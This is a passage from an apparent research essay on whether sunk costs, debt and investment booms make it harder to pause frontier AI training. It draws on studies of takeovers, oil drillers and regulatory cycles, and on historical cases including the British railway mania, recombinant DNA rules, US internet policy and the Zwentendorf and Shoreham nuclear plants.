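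The sunk cost experiments mostly used students, who had nothing to lose and decided within minutes. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) instead ran two experiments with innovation managers, who make such decisions for a living. They found that a past failure affects how far managers escalate their commitment to the next product, and that the effect depends on whether the failure was persisting with a bad project or abandoning a good one. A board whose members remember missing an earlier boom may therefore decide differently from one whose members remember a crash.

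In the theatre experiment, the effect of the ticket price had disappeared after about six months. A developer pays for computing continually, so the feeling of having just spent a lot would not fade in the same way.

A bigger obstacle to applying this research is that AI development isn't failing the way Staw's division was. Participants in these experiments learned that a project was losing money or that a rival had a better product. The argument for slowing AI is that it may be dangerous even if it makes a lot of money. A developer that continues because its models sell well isn't escalating commitment in the psychologists' sense, and none of these experiments asked people to give up a profitable project for the safety of others. The experiments apply most directly to a developer whose next model sells worse than expected. Such a developer might carry on when it should stop.

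Responsibility may still matter at frontier developers, because the people who chose to scale are often still in charge, as Anthropic's founders are. The trustees who can elect most of the company's board are closer to the successors in Staw's experiment, who inherited someone else's choice. They may be somewhat better placed to stop scaling, though the failed replications make this a weak reason to rely on them.

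Ministers are replaced more often, but they have to persuade the public, and appeals to sunk costs are popular. Arkes and Blumer quote two American senators who in 1981 defended an expensive canal project by arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent. The senators may have had other motives, but they evidently expected the argument to work. A nuclear industry executive of the same period hoped to start building plants before opponents noticed, after which "no one in their right mind will stop us". An AI company could follow the same strategy with data centres. This could work even on ministers who understood sunk costs, if they expected voters to blame them for the waste.

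## Statistical studies of indebted firms and of regulation during booms

Economists have also looked for the effects of sunk costs and debt in the records of real companies. These effects are hard to isolate because costs and debts don't fall on companies at random. A company that has spent a lot on a project usually had high hopes for it, and those hopes could explain why it continues. The best studies use chance events that changed what a company had spent or owed without changing its prospects.

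### Takeovers that cost more than planned

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found such an accident in company takeovers. Buyers often pay with their own shares, and many contracts fix the number of shares instead of their value. Suppose a buyer promises 10 million shares when they trade at $10. If a rising stock market lifts them to $10.85 in the three months or so before the deal completes, the takeover costs $108.5 million instead of $100 million, though the buyer has learned nothing new about the business and has no less cash.

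If managers ignored sunk costs, these chance increases in cost would not affect whether they later sold the business. Guenzel studied 279 American takeovers that the buyer later undid and similar ones that the buyer did not. A chance cost change at the 75th percentile, rather than the 25th, lowered the rate of sale by 8–9%. Financial distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate by close to 50%, so managers responded much more to bad news than to sunk costs.

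Stock market movements that did not change the purchase price had no such effect. Movements in the three months after completion did not predict sales, and neither did movements before completion if the contract had fixed the price in dollars.

The effect was 13% while the chief executive who made the takeover was still in charge. It was 7% under a successor, which is barely distinguishable from zero. This supports Staw's view that people escalate their commitments to justify their own choices, though laboratory tests of that view have had mixed results. The effect was also about 13% at companies with easy access to finance and 6% at those without it. It was no larger among young chief executives, who have the most to fear for their careers.

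Frontier developers whose founders are still in charge and whose investors are still eager resemble the companies where the effects were larger. But Guenzel estimates that when takeovers became more expensive by chance, the median sale of the acquired business came only 38 days later than it otherwise would have. If sunk costs delayed a pause in AI training by only that long, they would not matter much.

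An AI developer might delay longer because it has much larger sunk costs. Half of the chance cost changes fell within a range of 1.28% of the buyer's market value. If the estimated relationship held for an extra cost of 10%, the rate of sale would fall by almost half, but 10% is far outside the range of most of the data. A developer also has better reasons to continue, because it may get nothing for abandoning a training run, whereas a company that sells a business is paid for it.

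### Oil companies that would not wait

Debt can make a company hurry even when waiting would be more profitable. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) showed this with 69 American oil companies. A shale oil company first drills a well and later fractures the rock to release the oil, a step called completion. The company can leave a drilled well idle at almost no cost. Once the well is completed, its output is highest in the first month, so its profit depends heavily on the oil price at that time.

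The oil price collapsed in late 2014, but traders expected it to recover. In February 2015, oil for delivery in six months cost 11% more than oil for immediate delivery. A company could agree to sell at the higher price and leave its oil in the ground until delivery, so it could profit from waiting without gambling on a recovery.

Gilje and colleagues compared 3,557 wells that companies had drilled just before the collapse or in the same months a year earlier. After the collapse, most companies waited about a month longer to complete a well than they had the year before. The most indebted fifth didn't wait longer, which cost them about 5% of each well's value, or $124,000. The researchers compared wells within the same six-mile squares, so differences in the rock probably don't explain the result.

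Many of these companies had loans secured on their oil reserves, which they renegotiated with their banks about every six months. This table shows the share of their waiting wells that they completed around those talks:

| Companies | Month before renegotiation | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Most indebted fifth | 22% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 7% |

Before talks with their lenders, indebted companies completed more productive wells and were more likely to choose land without a working well. They weren't doing this to raise cash quickly, since a well cost about $3.5 million to complete and brought in at most $350,000 a month. Banks value completed wells more highly than idle ones, and a first well also shows them how much oil the surrounding land is likely to hold. Gilje and colleagues estimate that these choices raised the value of the companies' *collateral*, the assets a lender can take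 if the borrower doesn't pay, by 7–14%. Better loan terms may have made up for the lost profit, so the owners were not necessarily making a mistake.

The study's main weakness is that the companies chose their own debts. Badly run companies might both borrow too much and sell their oil too soon. But bad management alone would not explain why they hurried just before meeting their banks, since they had agreed on the meeting dates before the price collapsed.

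The hurry also affected the rest of the industry. According to Darden, the business school where two of the researchers teach, indebted companies helped keep oil production high, and prices stayed low for another year.

An AI developer in a similar position might release a model early, or start a training run before it was ready, to have something to show investors before a funding round. A pause would then be hardest to agree on just before the company needed money. But if investors care more about signed customers than about the next model, the developer will hurry to sell the models it already has. Lenders could even encourage caution by offering better terms to developers that had passed outside safety tests.

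### Indebted companies that took fewer risks

In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) found that 184 oil and gas companies took less risk in their investments when they were heavily indebted between 1997 and 2010. This contradicts the theory of risk shifting, under which such companies should take more risk with their lenders' money. Oil and gas companies report spending on exploratory wells, which look for new fields, separately from spending on wells in known fields. About 26% of the exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of the others. In years when a company was among the most indebted quarter, the share of its investment that went to exploration and other high-risk spending was about 22% lower.

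That comparison could be misleading, because lenders may lend more to companies that plan to play safe. Gilje therefore studied the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. Some companies suffered much more than others with similar debts because they owned a different mix of oil and gas. Their estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44%, compared with a rise from 4% to 18% for the other group. The harder-hit companies cut their risky investment relative to the others.

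The firms cut exploration most if they had bank loans, debts that fell due soon, or strict covenants. None of the banks' contracts limited exploration, but a company about to breach a covenant or ask for a new loan has good reason not to alarm its bank. A developer that borrows from a few banks for short periods might be cautious for the same reason, while one that has sold long-term bonds to many investors would feel less pressure.

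Gilje argues that oil companies should be more tempted to gamble than most, because a successful well can rescue a company within months, whereas research usually takes years to produce returns. Training a frontier model also takes months, so the absence of risk shifting among oil companies is moderately good evidence against expecting it at AI developers.

Oil companies can reduce their risks more easily than AI developers because they can sell their output years ahead, while no similar market exists for the output of a developer's next model. Babenko and Tserlukevich (2020), in *Debt Financing and Risk Management*, found that oil and gas producers that borrowed more also hedged more against price changes, and that 53.6% of their loan agreements required a minimum level of hedging.

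Results from other industries are mixed. *In the Path of the Storm* examined industrial companies after hurricanes raised their risk of failure. Moderately distressed companies moved into riskier lines of business at their lenders' expense, while more distressed ones, if anything, moved into safer ones. An earlier study by Eisdorfer, which Gilje cites, found that uncertainty led distressed companies to invest more, as the theory of risk shifting predicts.

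There is also evidence that debts reduce investment. Wittry (2019), in *(Debt) Overhang*, found debt overhang among mining and drilling companies that owed money for restoring the land. These obligations resemble compute commitments because a company owes them without having borrowed. Gilje and Taillard (2017) found that oil and gas companies invested less, sold assets and paid down debt when they suddenly became less able to protect themselves against price changes. The effect came mainly from companies that already owed a lot.

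If AI developers behaved like most of these companies, one that got into financial trouble would probably cut its most ambitious training run instead of betting everything on it. That would slow scaling but might not make AI safer, because a developer can also reduce its financial risk by selling a profitable model that it hasn't tested properly. Oil exploration is risky mainly for the company and its lenders, so these studies provide little evidence about how debt affects a company's willingness to endanger other people.

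### Regulators in a boom

The evidence that booms weaken restraint is more consistent for governments than for companies, but less rigorous. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reviews ten financial booms and crashes, from Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing boom of the 2000s. Governments usually loosened financial rules or enforced them less strictly before and during the boom, then tightened them after the crash. They often also subsidised lending, even while saying that markets should be left alone.

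Sweden fits the pattern least well. It removed old restrictions on its banks, but supervision did not weaken, which Dagher attributes to good government and little corruption. It still had a banking crisis in the 1990s, partly because its exchange rate was unsustainable.

Dagher relied mostly on historians' accounts because regulation is hard to measure. The budget of the US Securities and Exchange Commission fits the pattern of regulation loosening during booms and tightening after crashes. It rose steadily from 1985 to 1995, stopped growing in real terms during the dot-com boom, and grew rapidly after the crash. In Ireland, however, spending on supervisory staff kept rising through the housing boom while the government openly promoted light regulation. Budgets can therefore fail to reflect a change in how strictly regulators use their powers.

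A bigger problem is the choice of cases. Dagher took most of them from a well-known list of financial bubbles, so all ten ended in a crash. If some governments kept their rules tight during a boom and so avoided a crash, they would be missing from the list. The cases are good evidence that governments often loosen rules before a crash, but they cannot show how often governments loosen them during booms in general.

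If AI followed the same pattern, governments would become less willing to limit it as investment grew. They had few limits on training to begin with, so the main signs would be failed bills and unenforced rules. They would tighten the rules after a crash, but perhaps not the ones that matter for safety. Voters conclude from a financial crash that banks were taking dangerous risks, but they might conclude from a crash in AI shares only that the shares were overpriced. Governments might then limit lending to data centres instead of limiting training.

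Using World Bank surveys from 2001 to 2011, Dagher found that countries tightened their banking rules more when a banking crisis had cost the government more. An expensive AI accident might likewise lead governments to tighten rules on AI training. But they cannot wait for a disaster before acting if it might be one that nobody recovers from.

### Donors and borrowers in the mortgage boom

Researchers could measure political pressure more directly in the American mortgage boom of the 2000s. At the peak, lenders issued $600 billion a year in *subprime* mortgages, loans to home buyers with poor credit histories. *Congressional Support for Subprime Lending* (Blanton, 2010) summarises a study by the economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi, who compared votes in Congress on more than 700 housing bills with the industry's campaign contributions and the number of subprime borrowers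 in each district.

The industry's contributions rose by 80% between 2002 and 2006, and it directed them to members whose districts had many subprime borrowers. Both contributions and the share of subprime borrowers in a district became better predictors of how its representative voted. The link between borrowers and votes was stronger in 2004, when subprime lending was taking off, than in 1996, when it was a small part of the market. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi concluded that the pressure to expand subprime lending came from both lenders and borrowers.

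The link between contributions and votes does not prove that money changed votes, because an industry may give to politicians who already agree with it. Districts with many subprime borrowers may also differ in other ways, such as income. But income could only explain why the link between subprime borrowers and votes grew stronger if it also became more important to those votes over the same years. This makes it more likely that the spread of subprime loans changed politics, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

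The study suggests that AI companies will find it easier to resist limits once many voters depend on them, which would make Olson's argument about small groups less relevant. But subprime borrowers needed lenders to keep lending, whereas people who use AI at work can keep using today's models if training stops. The closer equivalents of subprime borrowers are people whose jobs or local taxes depend on building more data centres, and there are far fewer of them than AI users.

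### Whether booms loosen rules or loose rules cause booms

Loose rules and booms could occur together because booms create political pressure to loosen rules, because loose rules let lenders fuel a boom, or because optimism causes both. Suppose, for example, that a financial rule costs the economy 2 units a year and prevents a crisis that would cost 100. The rule is worth having if the chance of a crisis is above 2% a year. If a run of good years convinces everyone that the chance has fallen from 4% to 1%, even an honest official will want to repeal the rule. Investors who share this belief will also borrow more, so the boom and the repeal will coincide without either causing the other.

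Dagher calls this the sentiment hypothesis. Elections could add to the effect. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters their competence. In the model, rules become too loose in good times, even judged by what people knew when they made them.

In almost all of Dagher's cases, the boom followed a period of deregulation, which gives some support to the idea that loose rules cause booms. But supervision often weakened further once the boom was under way, and the mortgage study suggests that the growth of lending changed how Congress voted. Loose rules and booms probably encourage each other, with optimism strengthening both effects.

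*Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) studied 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the risk of a financial crisis was highest where regulation was moderately strict. It estimated that loosening strict rules raises the risk, but loosening moderate ones lowers it. Countries choose their rules partly in response to past crises, so this result too is uncertain evidence about causes.

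The best way to keep a slowdown possible depends on why heavy investment and loose rules occur together. If investment weakens rules, governments could limit how much companies borrow and build. If optimism causes both, limiting investment would achieve little, and better evidence about the dangers of AI would help more. If loose rules attract investment, a credible limit on training would work best when set before companies had built much.

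Optimism about AI also differs from optimism about finance. A banker who expects a boom to last usually thinks a crash is unlikely, but many people who expect the most from AI also want to slow it down. High expectations should therefore weaken support for AI rules only among people who think AI will be safe or who don't think about its safety.

### Borrowing against oil that has not flowed

An oil discovery raises a country's expected income years before any money arrives, which makes it the closest measured parallel to expected AI abundance. It is also a better test of the effects of optimism than a financial boom, because a government can encourage companies to look for oil but cannot create it by changing its policies.

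In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (2017), the economists James Cust and David Mihalyi compared countries' economic growth after giant oil and gas discoveries with International Monetary Fund forecasts. Growth tended to fall short of the forecasts even before production began, mainly in countries with weak political institutions. They called this the *presource curse* because the better-known resource curse is about countries already producing oil.

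Their explanation is that discoveries raise expectations, which lead governments to borrow and spend too much. Growth figures alone cannot confirm this. Growth can fall short of a forecast because the economy did badly or because the forecaster was too optimistic, and governments that borrow heavily after a discovery may have managed their finances badly before it.

A delay in revenue costs a government more if it has borrowed against that revenue. Suppose a government expects oil revenue of 10 a year, starting in five years, and borrows 8 a year until then at 5% interest. When the oil arrives, it owes about 44 and spends 22% of the revenue on interest. If the oil is two years late and the government keeps borrowing, it owes about 65 and spends 33% on interest. A government that had not borrowed would also lose two years of revenue, but it would owe no interest.

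A government that borrows against growth from AI would face the same problem in a slowdown, even if all the growth eventually arrived. However, the countries with the clearest disappointments had weak institutions. Most frontier developers are in the United States, which can borrow far more easily than those countries. The effect might be stronger in poorer countries that have borrowed to prepare for AI, but they have little influence over how fast developers train new models.

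Cust and Mihalyi also measured economic growth, not whether governments became less willing to leave oil in the ground. A government short of money would probably want to extract its oil sooner, but it might be unable to pay for the pipelines and ports needed to export it. Borrowing against expected AI wealth could have the same mixed effect.

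## Historical cases in which a boom weakened restraint

Booms and loose rules often occur together in statistical data, but it is easier to see which came first in single cases. If money weakened a rule, the investors must have arrived before the rule changed. Three booms left good enough records to check this: British railways in the 1840s, genetic engineering in the 1970s and the American internet in the 1990s. Restraint ended up weaker in all three, so they can't show how often that happens. In other cases, some governments gave up nuclear plants and supersonic airliners despite heavy investment.

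### British railways, 1844 to 1847

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament to build a line, so Parliament could stop any railway by rejecting its bill. In 1844 William Gladstone, the minister who ran the Board of Trade, tried to add two controls. One was a law letting the government cut a railway's fares or buy the railway. The other was a board of officials to judge each proposed line before Parliament did.

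The law was weak by the time it passed. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, the Treasury could cut fares only after 21 years, only if the railway was making at least 10% a year, and only if the Treasury guaranteed that profits would stay at 10%. The government could also buy a railway after 21 years for 25 times its annual profit, but Parliament would first have to pass another law providing the money. Railways that Parliament had approved before 1844 were exempt from both powers. The main duty that applied at once was to run a train every weekday, with seats and shelter from the weather, for a penny a mile.

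Gladstone had wanted more. The committee he chaired proposed a 15-year wait, according to The Peel Web's *The Select Committee of 1844 on Railways*. When MPs debated the bill, one complained that 16 of its 48 clauses dealt with state purchase, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Edward Strutt, who later ran a railway commission, recalled in Hansard's *Railways Bill* that the companies had strongly opposed the bill and that each side then made a concession. The companies probably also had sympathisers on the committee. An MP noted in Hansard that Gladstone had proposed twelve railway directors or shareholders as members, compared with two on a similar committee in 1837. Another committee member said in Hansard that no arrangement was likely to succeed without the railway owners' consent.

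These concessions came before most of the boom. Parliament approved 37 railway projects with £18 million of capital in 1844, and 118 projects with £60 million the next year. The pressure in 1844 must therefore have come mainly from companies that already had railways.

The board lasted about a year. Its five members, under Lord Dalhousie, reported on whether each proposed railway deserved approval. By February 1845, according to Hansard, MPs understood that the reports would not be conclusive, and in July the government ended them. Dalhousie said in Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade* that the government had considered the Commons' own committees and the feeling in Parliament. He denied that the board had failed. By his count, the Commons had confirmed 123 of its 151 decisions and departed from 15, but he did not account for the other 13. MPs evidently resented the board's right to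 give opinions, even though they agreed with most of them.

By then investors expected a great deal from railways. The companies that Parliament approved in 1845 promised dividends of about 6.4% on average, and investors hoped for 10%, according to Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*. Odlyzko estimated what those hopes implied for the British network by 1853:

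| | Expected by 1853 | Actual in 1853 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway | 11,500 | 6,805 |
| Cost per mile | £23,000 | £38,900 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,000 | £2,530 |

Each pound invested in the railways brought in half the revenue investors had hoped for. Yet they underestimated long-term growth. Odlyzko found no prospectus from the period that forecast continuing growth in traffic, but by 1913 the railways were earning seven times as much as in 1853.

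Odlyzko notes elsewhere that individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, provided almost all the money. MPs invested too, with 42 on the companies' lists of larger subscribers in 1845 and 120 in 1846. Many other MPs had constituents who owned railway shares or wanted a station.

Parliament had anticipated this conflict of interest. Its 1844 rules assigned railway bills to committees of five MPs and barred MPs from judging a line they had invested in or one that affected their constituents. But two MPs could still help each other. In 1846 Viscount Pollington, who represented Pontefract, sat on the committee for a railway through Guildford. Ross Mangles, who represented Guildford and had several thousand pounds invested in that railway, sat on the committee for a line serving Pontefract, and both lines passed.

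Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, tested whether MPs often traded votes in this way. Companies had fixed their routes and found their first investors before anyone knew which MPs would sit on which committees, so chance largely determined whether two MPs could trade votes. An MP's railways were more likely to pass if the railways of possible trading partners also passed. From the strength of this link, they estimated that vote trading produced about 73 approvals across 1845 and 1846, nearly a quarter of the total (34% in 1845 and 16% in 1846).

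The committees didn't report how their members voted, so the estimate depends on ruling out other reasons for the link. For 1845, Esteves and Geisler Mesevage tested whether some MPs had just backed better railways, using the board's recommendations as a measure of quality, and their result held. Railways that could have benefited from a vote trade also had share prices about 31% lower than those of similar companies, or 16% lower after adjusting for money that shareholders still owed on their shares. The gap was not statistically significant in every version of the test. If these figures are right, investors lost between a third of 1% and 1% of a year's GDP, though some of that money went to contractors and landowners.

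The rule against conflicts of interest stayed in force throughout, so a count of repealed rules would not have shown that restraint had weakened.

The end of the board may have mattered less than it seems. Odlyzko points out that Parliament approved 49% of schemes both in 1845, when it had the board's advice (121 of 249), and in 1846, when it did not (272 of 558). The economist Mark Casson argues that a stronger board would have prevented a lot of waste, because 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have done the work of the 20,000 that Britain eventually built. Odlyzko replies that the officials would have made the same mistakes as the investors. Most people, including the prime minister, Robert Peel, wanted railways to run straight between big cities, but much of the traffic turned out to be local.

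Odlyzko is probably right about the officials, but the equal approval rates are weaker evidence than they look because committees often had to choose between competing lines. A committee that approves one of every two lines will have the same approval rate however many railways the country needs. Applications more than doubled in 1846, so the same rate produced more than twice as many railways. To keep the total down, Parliament would have had to become stricter as the boom grew.

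The Commons did tighten one rule in July 1845, less than three weeks after the government ended the board's reports, when it doubled the deposit on railway shares from 5% to 10%. Lord Granville Somerset said that some such rule was necessary to stop the mania, according to Hansard. Other MPs objected that investors had signed contracts relying on the old rule. The Commons exempted schemes that had already registered, but the House of Lords did not, The Spectator reported that August. Even MPs who wanted to end the speculation therefore gave a partial exemption to investors who had already committed money.

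By the spring of 1846, many investors wanted to stop. Peel told the Commons in April that 519 railway bills awaited a decision, according to Hansard. Together they would have raised £304 million, more than half of a year's GDP. Building costs had risen and share prices had dropped. In 1845, buyers had offered £22 for Caledonian Railway shares on which investors had paid in £10, but the shares now sold for less than £7. Yet Peel believed that in nine out of ten companies still waiting for an Act, the directors could not dissolve the company without every shareholder's agreement. He proposed letting shareholders meet and withdraw, which also spared the government from choosing which lines to drop.

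Company law kept these investors locked in even though they no longer believed in the boom. If AI investors ever lost faith but were still locked in, a government might be able to slow development just by making it easier for them to cancel their contracts.

Railway companies defeated stricter control in 1847, even though railway shares crashed that year. Parliament had created a railway commission in 1846, on the understanding that a second law would give it powers. Strutt, who ran the commission, introduced a bill that would have let it report on proposed lines and fares and inspect the companies' books. The bill's opponents promised to delay it by every means the Commons allowed, and the government withdrew it. Colonel Sibthorp, a backbencher, predicted that ministers would "truckle to the railway interest" in the next Parliament as well. George Hudson, an MP who ran several railways,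 promised to oppose any new version.

The commission lasted only until 1851 (Parris, *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain*). Another mania followed in the 1860s and added about as much track as the first. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, blames it partly on relaxed regulation. By contrast, governments tightened their rules after most of the financial crises that Dagher studied.

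Parliament kept its legal right to regulate the railways throughout. From May 1845, every new railway Act contained a clause that made the company subject to any later general law and allowed its fares to be revised. Strutt could therefore say that the companies had received ample notice, but they were still powerful enough to block his bill. A government that lets AI developers build now and reserves the right to limit them later could likewise find them powerful enough to block those limits.

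Restraint would probably have been weak even without the mania. Gladstone had already backed down in 1844, and MPs disliked letting officials judge bills that they considered Parliament's business. The boom mainly flooded Parliament with bills and gave many more MPs a reason to pass them.

### Genetic engineering, 1974 to 1982

The railway mania mainly endangered investors' savings, whereas biologists in 1974 feared that their own experiments might spread disease. They had recently learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

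This moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They banned six kinds of experiment and set four levels of containment for the rest, from an ordinary laboratory to the kind of sealed one used for the deadliest germs. Scientists could lose their NIH grants for breaking the rules, but companies were free to ignore them.

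The NIH then relaxed its guidelines several times, while new companies formed to exploit the technique:

| Year | Rules | Evidence on safety | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines (June) | Mostly expert judgment | Genentech starts (April) |
| 1977 | NIH proposes relaxing them (September) | Experts on infection meet at Falmouth (June) | Genentech makes a human hormone in bacteria |
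| 1978 | First major relaxation (December) | Experts on viruses meet in Britain (January) | Genentech makes human insulin |
| 1979 | | Scientists publish tests on mice | |
| 1980 | Most work with weakened *E. coli* needs only the lowest containment (January) | | Supreme Court allows a patent on a living organism (June); Genentech sells shares to the public (October) |
| 1981–82 | NIH exempts most of this work and replaces its bans with case-by-case review | | Cetus, another biotechnology company, raises over $100 million |

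The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial hopes explain much of this. In her account, scientists had done few direct tests of the dangers, and they and officials read the evidence in the most reassuring way because universities, companies and countries were competing for the rewards. One of her main examples is the Falmouth meeting. The letter reporting its results stressed that K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not become an epidemic germ. Wright found that the participants had been less sure about other dangers, such as K-12 passing its new genes to hardier bacteria.

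The scientists' own explanation was that the work had turned out safer than they feared. K-12 survives poorly in the human gut. In the mouse tests, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. Critics replied that some forms of the DNA did infect mice when researchers injected them, though much less readily than the virus itself. Decades of experiments since have not produced a known outbreak.

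The timing suggests that money did not cause the first relaxation. The NIH proposed it when only a handful of small biotech companies existed, three years before Genentech went public. University scientists also had a strong reason of their own to want looser rules, because they wanted to get on with their research. In 1977 they lobbied hard against bills in Congress that would have put the guidelines into law, and none passed.

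But Wright's argument is about hopes as well as money, and people already had high hopes for the technique in 1977. Reassuring evidence arrived the same year, so the timing doesn't show whether the hopes or the evidence loosened the rules. If AI safety test results improve while investment grows, observers will have the same trouble telling which one led to looser rules.

The later changes fit Wright's argument better. Most of the evidence concerned K-12 in small laboratory cultures, but by 1982 the NIH had also exempted much of the work with yeast. It had let companies exceed its ten-litre limit on cultures, even though a leaking factory tank could expose workers to far more bacteria than a broken flask. But commercial pressure didn't always prevail. Early in 1982, soon after the first rush into biotechnology shares, the NIH's advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines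 voluntary for everyone.

The guidelines would almost certainly have weakened even without the companies, because the NIH meant to revise them as evidence came in and the scientists who had to follow them wanted them relaxed. Britain loosened its rules over the same years with far fewer biotechnology companies, though fear of falling behind the Americans may have contributed. The boom probably made the changes faster and broader.

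Strict containment did not return after biotechnology shares slumped in 1983 and 1984. Regulators later tightened their supervision of gene therapy because Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial in 1999, not because investors had lost money.

### The American internet, 1996 to 2000

The US government had lifted its main restraint on internet commerce before the boom began. The National Science Foundation paid for the country's main network and had reserved it for research and education. It relaxed this rule in the early 1990s and closed the network in April 1995, leaving private companies to carry the traffic. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, went public that August, and the boom in internet shares followed. Over the next five years, the government's internet policy consisted mostly of promises not to regulate.

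Expected growth was often the stated reason for weakening restraint. In *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, the Clinton administration predicted that online commerce could be worth tens of billions of dollars by 2000 and argued that governments had to avoid regulating it for it to reach its potential. The forecast was sound, since American shops alone sold more than $25 billion of goods online in 2000. But this doesn't show whether light regulation was necessary for the growth.

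Congress had given a similar reason in 1996 for section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Congress noted in the law that the internet had flourished with very little regulation and declared that it should stay that way. The law's sponsors also wanted to protect companies that moderated their sites. In 1995 a court had treated an online service as a publisher, liable for its users' posts, partly because it tried to remove offensive ones.

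In October 1998, Congress banned new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, along with any tax that singled out online trade. Supporters warned that about 30,000 tax authorities could otherwise stifle a young industry. The ban did not cover ordinary sales tax, but many online shops already avoided collecting it. In a 1992 mail-order case, the Supreme Court had upheld a rule that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had premises or staff there. Online shops' largest tax advantage therefore came from a ruling unrelated to the boom.

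The clearest loosening of an existing restraint was in US export controls on strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The government had long restricted these exports, treating the software much like a weapon. Software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals and that online shopping needed secure payments. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, two months before internet shares peaked, although police and intelligence agencies had wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading. The boom made the companies' case more persuasive, but the controls would probably not have lasted much longer even without it, because foreign competitors already sold similar products and some judges had found that the controls violated free speech.

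Money already invested explains little of the earlier internet policy. About half of American households owned shares by 2000, directly or through funds and pensions, but the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares roughly tripled between the tax ban and its peak in March 2000. The administration and Congress had chosen light regulation before most of that wealth existed. They acted on expected gains and on a preference, which American regulators had held since the 1970s, for leaving computer services alone. Without the boom, internet policy would probably have been much the same.

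In the same month as the tax ban, Congress also limited what information websites could collect about children under 13. Legislators who wanted the industry to grow were still willing to restrain it when they saw a specific harm to a group that voters cared about.

The Nasdaq had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Congress had already renewed the tax ban, and it made the ban permanent in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had asked for a general law on online privacy in May 2000 but dropped the request the next year under a new chairman. The main new restraint was the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened accounting rules to protect investors after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act had almost no effect on internet services.

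## Historical cases in which heavy investment did not prevent a stop

In November 1978, Austrians voted against switching on a nuclear power plant that had been finished for two years. A decade later, the governor of New York closed another finished plant. Both decisions contradicted a nuclear industry executive's view that nobody in their right mind would stop a plant once construction was under way.

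Finished nuclear plants are a hard test of whether past spending prevents a stop. The owners have already paid most of the cost and a reactor is fairly cheap to run, so even an owner who ignores sunk costs has a good reason to start it.

### Austria's unused reactor

Eight Austrian electricity companies, mostly publicly owned, built a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube between 1972 and 1976. The journalist Hausensteiner puts the construction cost at 5.2 billion schillings, or almost €380 million. Both large parties supported nuclear power, and the government planned several more reactors.

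As protests against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant grew, Austria's Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, tried to win conservative votes in parliament for starting it. When he failed, he called a referendum, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a page by the country's museum of contemporary history (hdgö). When Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, the conservatives campaigned hard against the plant. Voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

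With a margin that small, either fear of a nuclear accident or the chance to get rid of Kreisky could have decided the result. In *Austria*, a chapter on the country's nuclear policy, Müller calls the rejection an accident of party competition. Kreisky stayed in office, and his party won its biggest election victory the next year.

Austria's parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978, but the owners of the Zwentendorf plant expected politicians to change their minds. They sealed the ends of the pipes in plastic to prevent rust and kept much of the staff on to simulate running the reactor. Supporters and opponents each organised a national petition in 1980, but neither achieved anything (Martinovsky, 2012, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*). The owners gave up in March 1985, by which time the plant had cost 14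 billion schillings, including years of maintenance. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended the remaining attempts to lift the ban, which is still in force.

The investment therefore created pressure to reverse the decision, and the owners spent a lot more money in the hope of a reversal. But they were not a very determined lobby. Austria's electricity companies had preferred dams and turned to nuclear power only after the government cut its subsidies for large dams. Their losses fell on customers and taxpayers, who were largely the same people as the voters. The country also had other ways to make electricity, and engineers from Zwentendorf helped plan a coal and gas plant next door. A government that stopped AI training would face private owners with more to lose, and it could not get the benefits of a stronger model from older technology.

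### Shoreham and the customers who paid for it

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private electricity supplier in New York, announced its Shoreham reactor in 1965 with an expected cost of up to $75 million. It eventually spent $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in interest, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). LILCO blamed most of the increase on changing federal safety rules.

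One of those rules, which federal regulators adopted after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, required nuclear operators to plan evacuations with state and local governments. It also gave those governments a way to stop the plant, which they did not have when LILCO started building it. In 1983, with major construction complete, the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any plan from LILCO.

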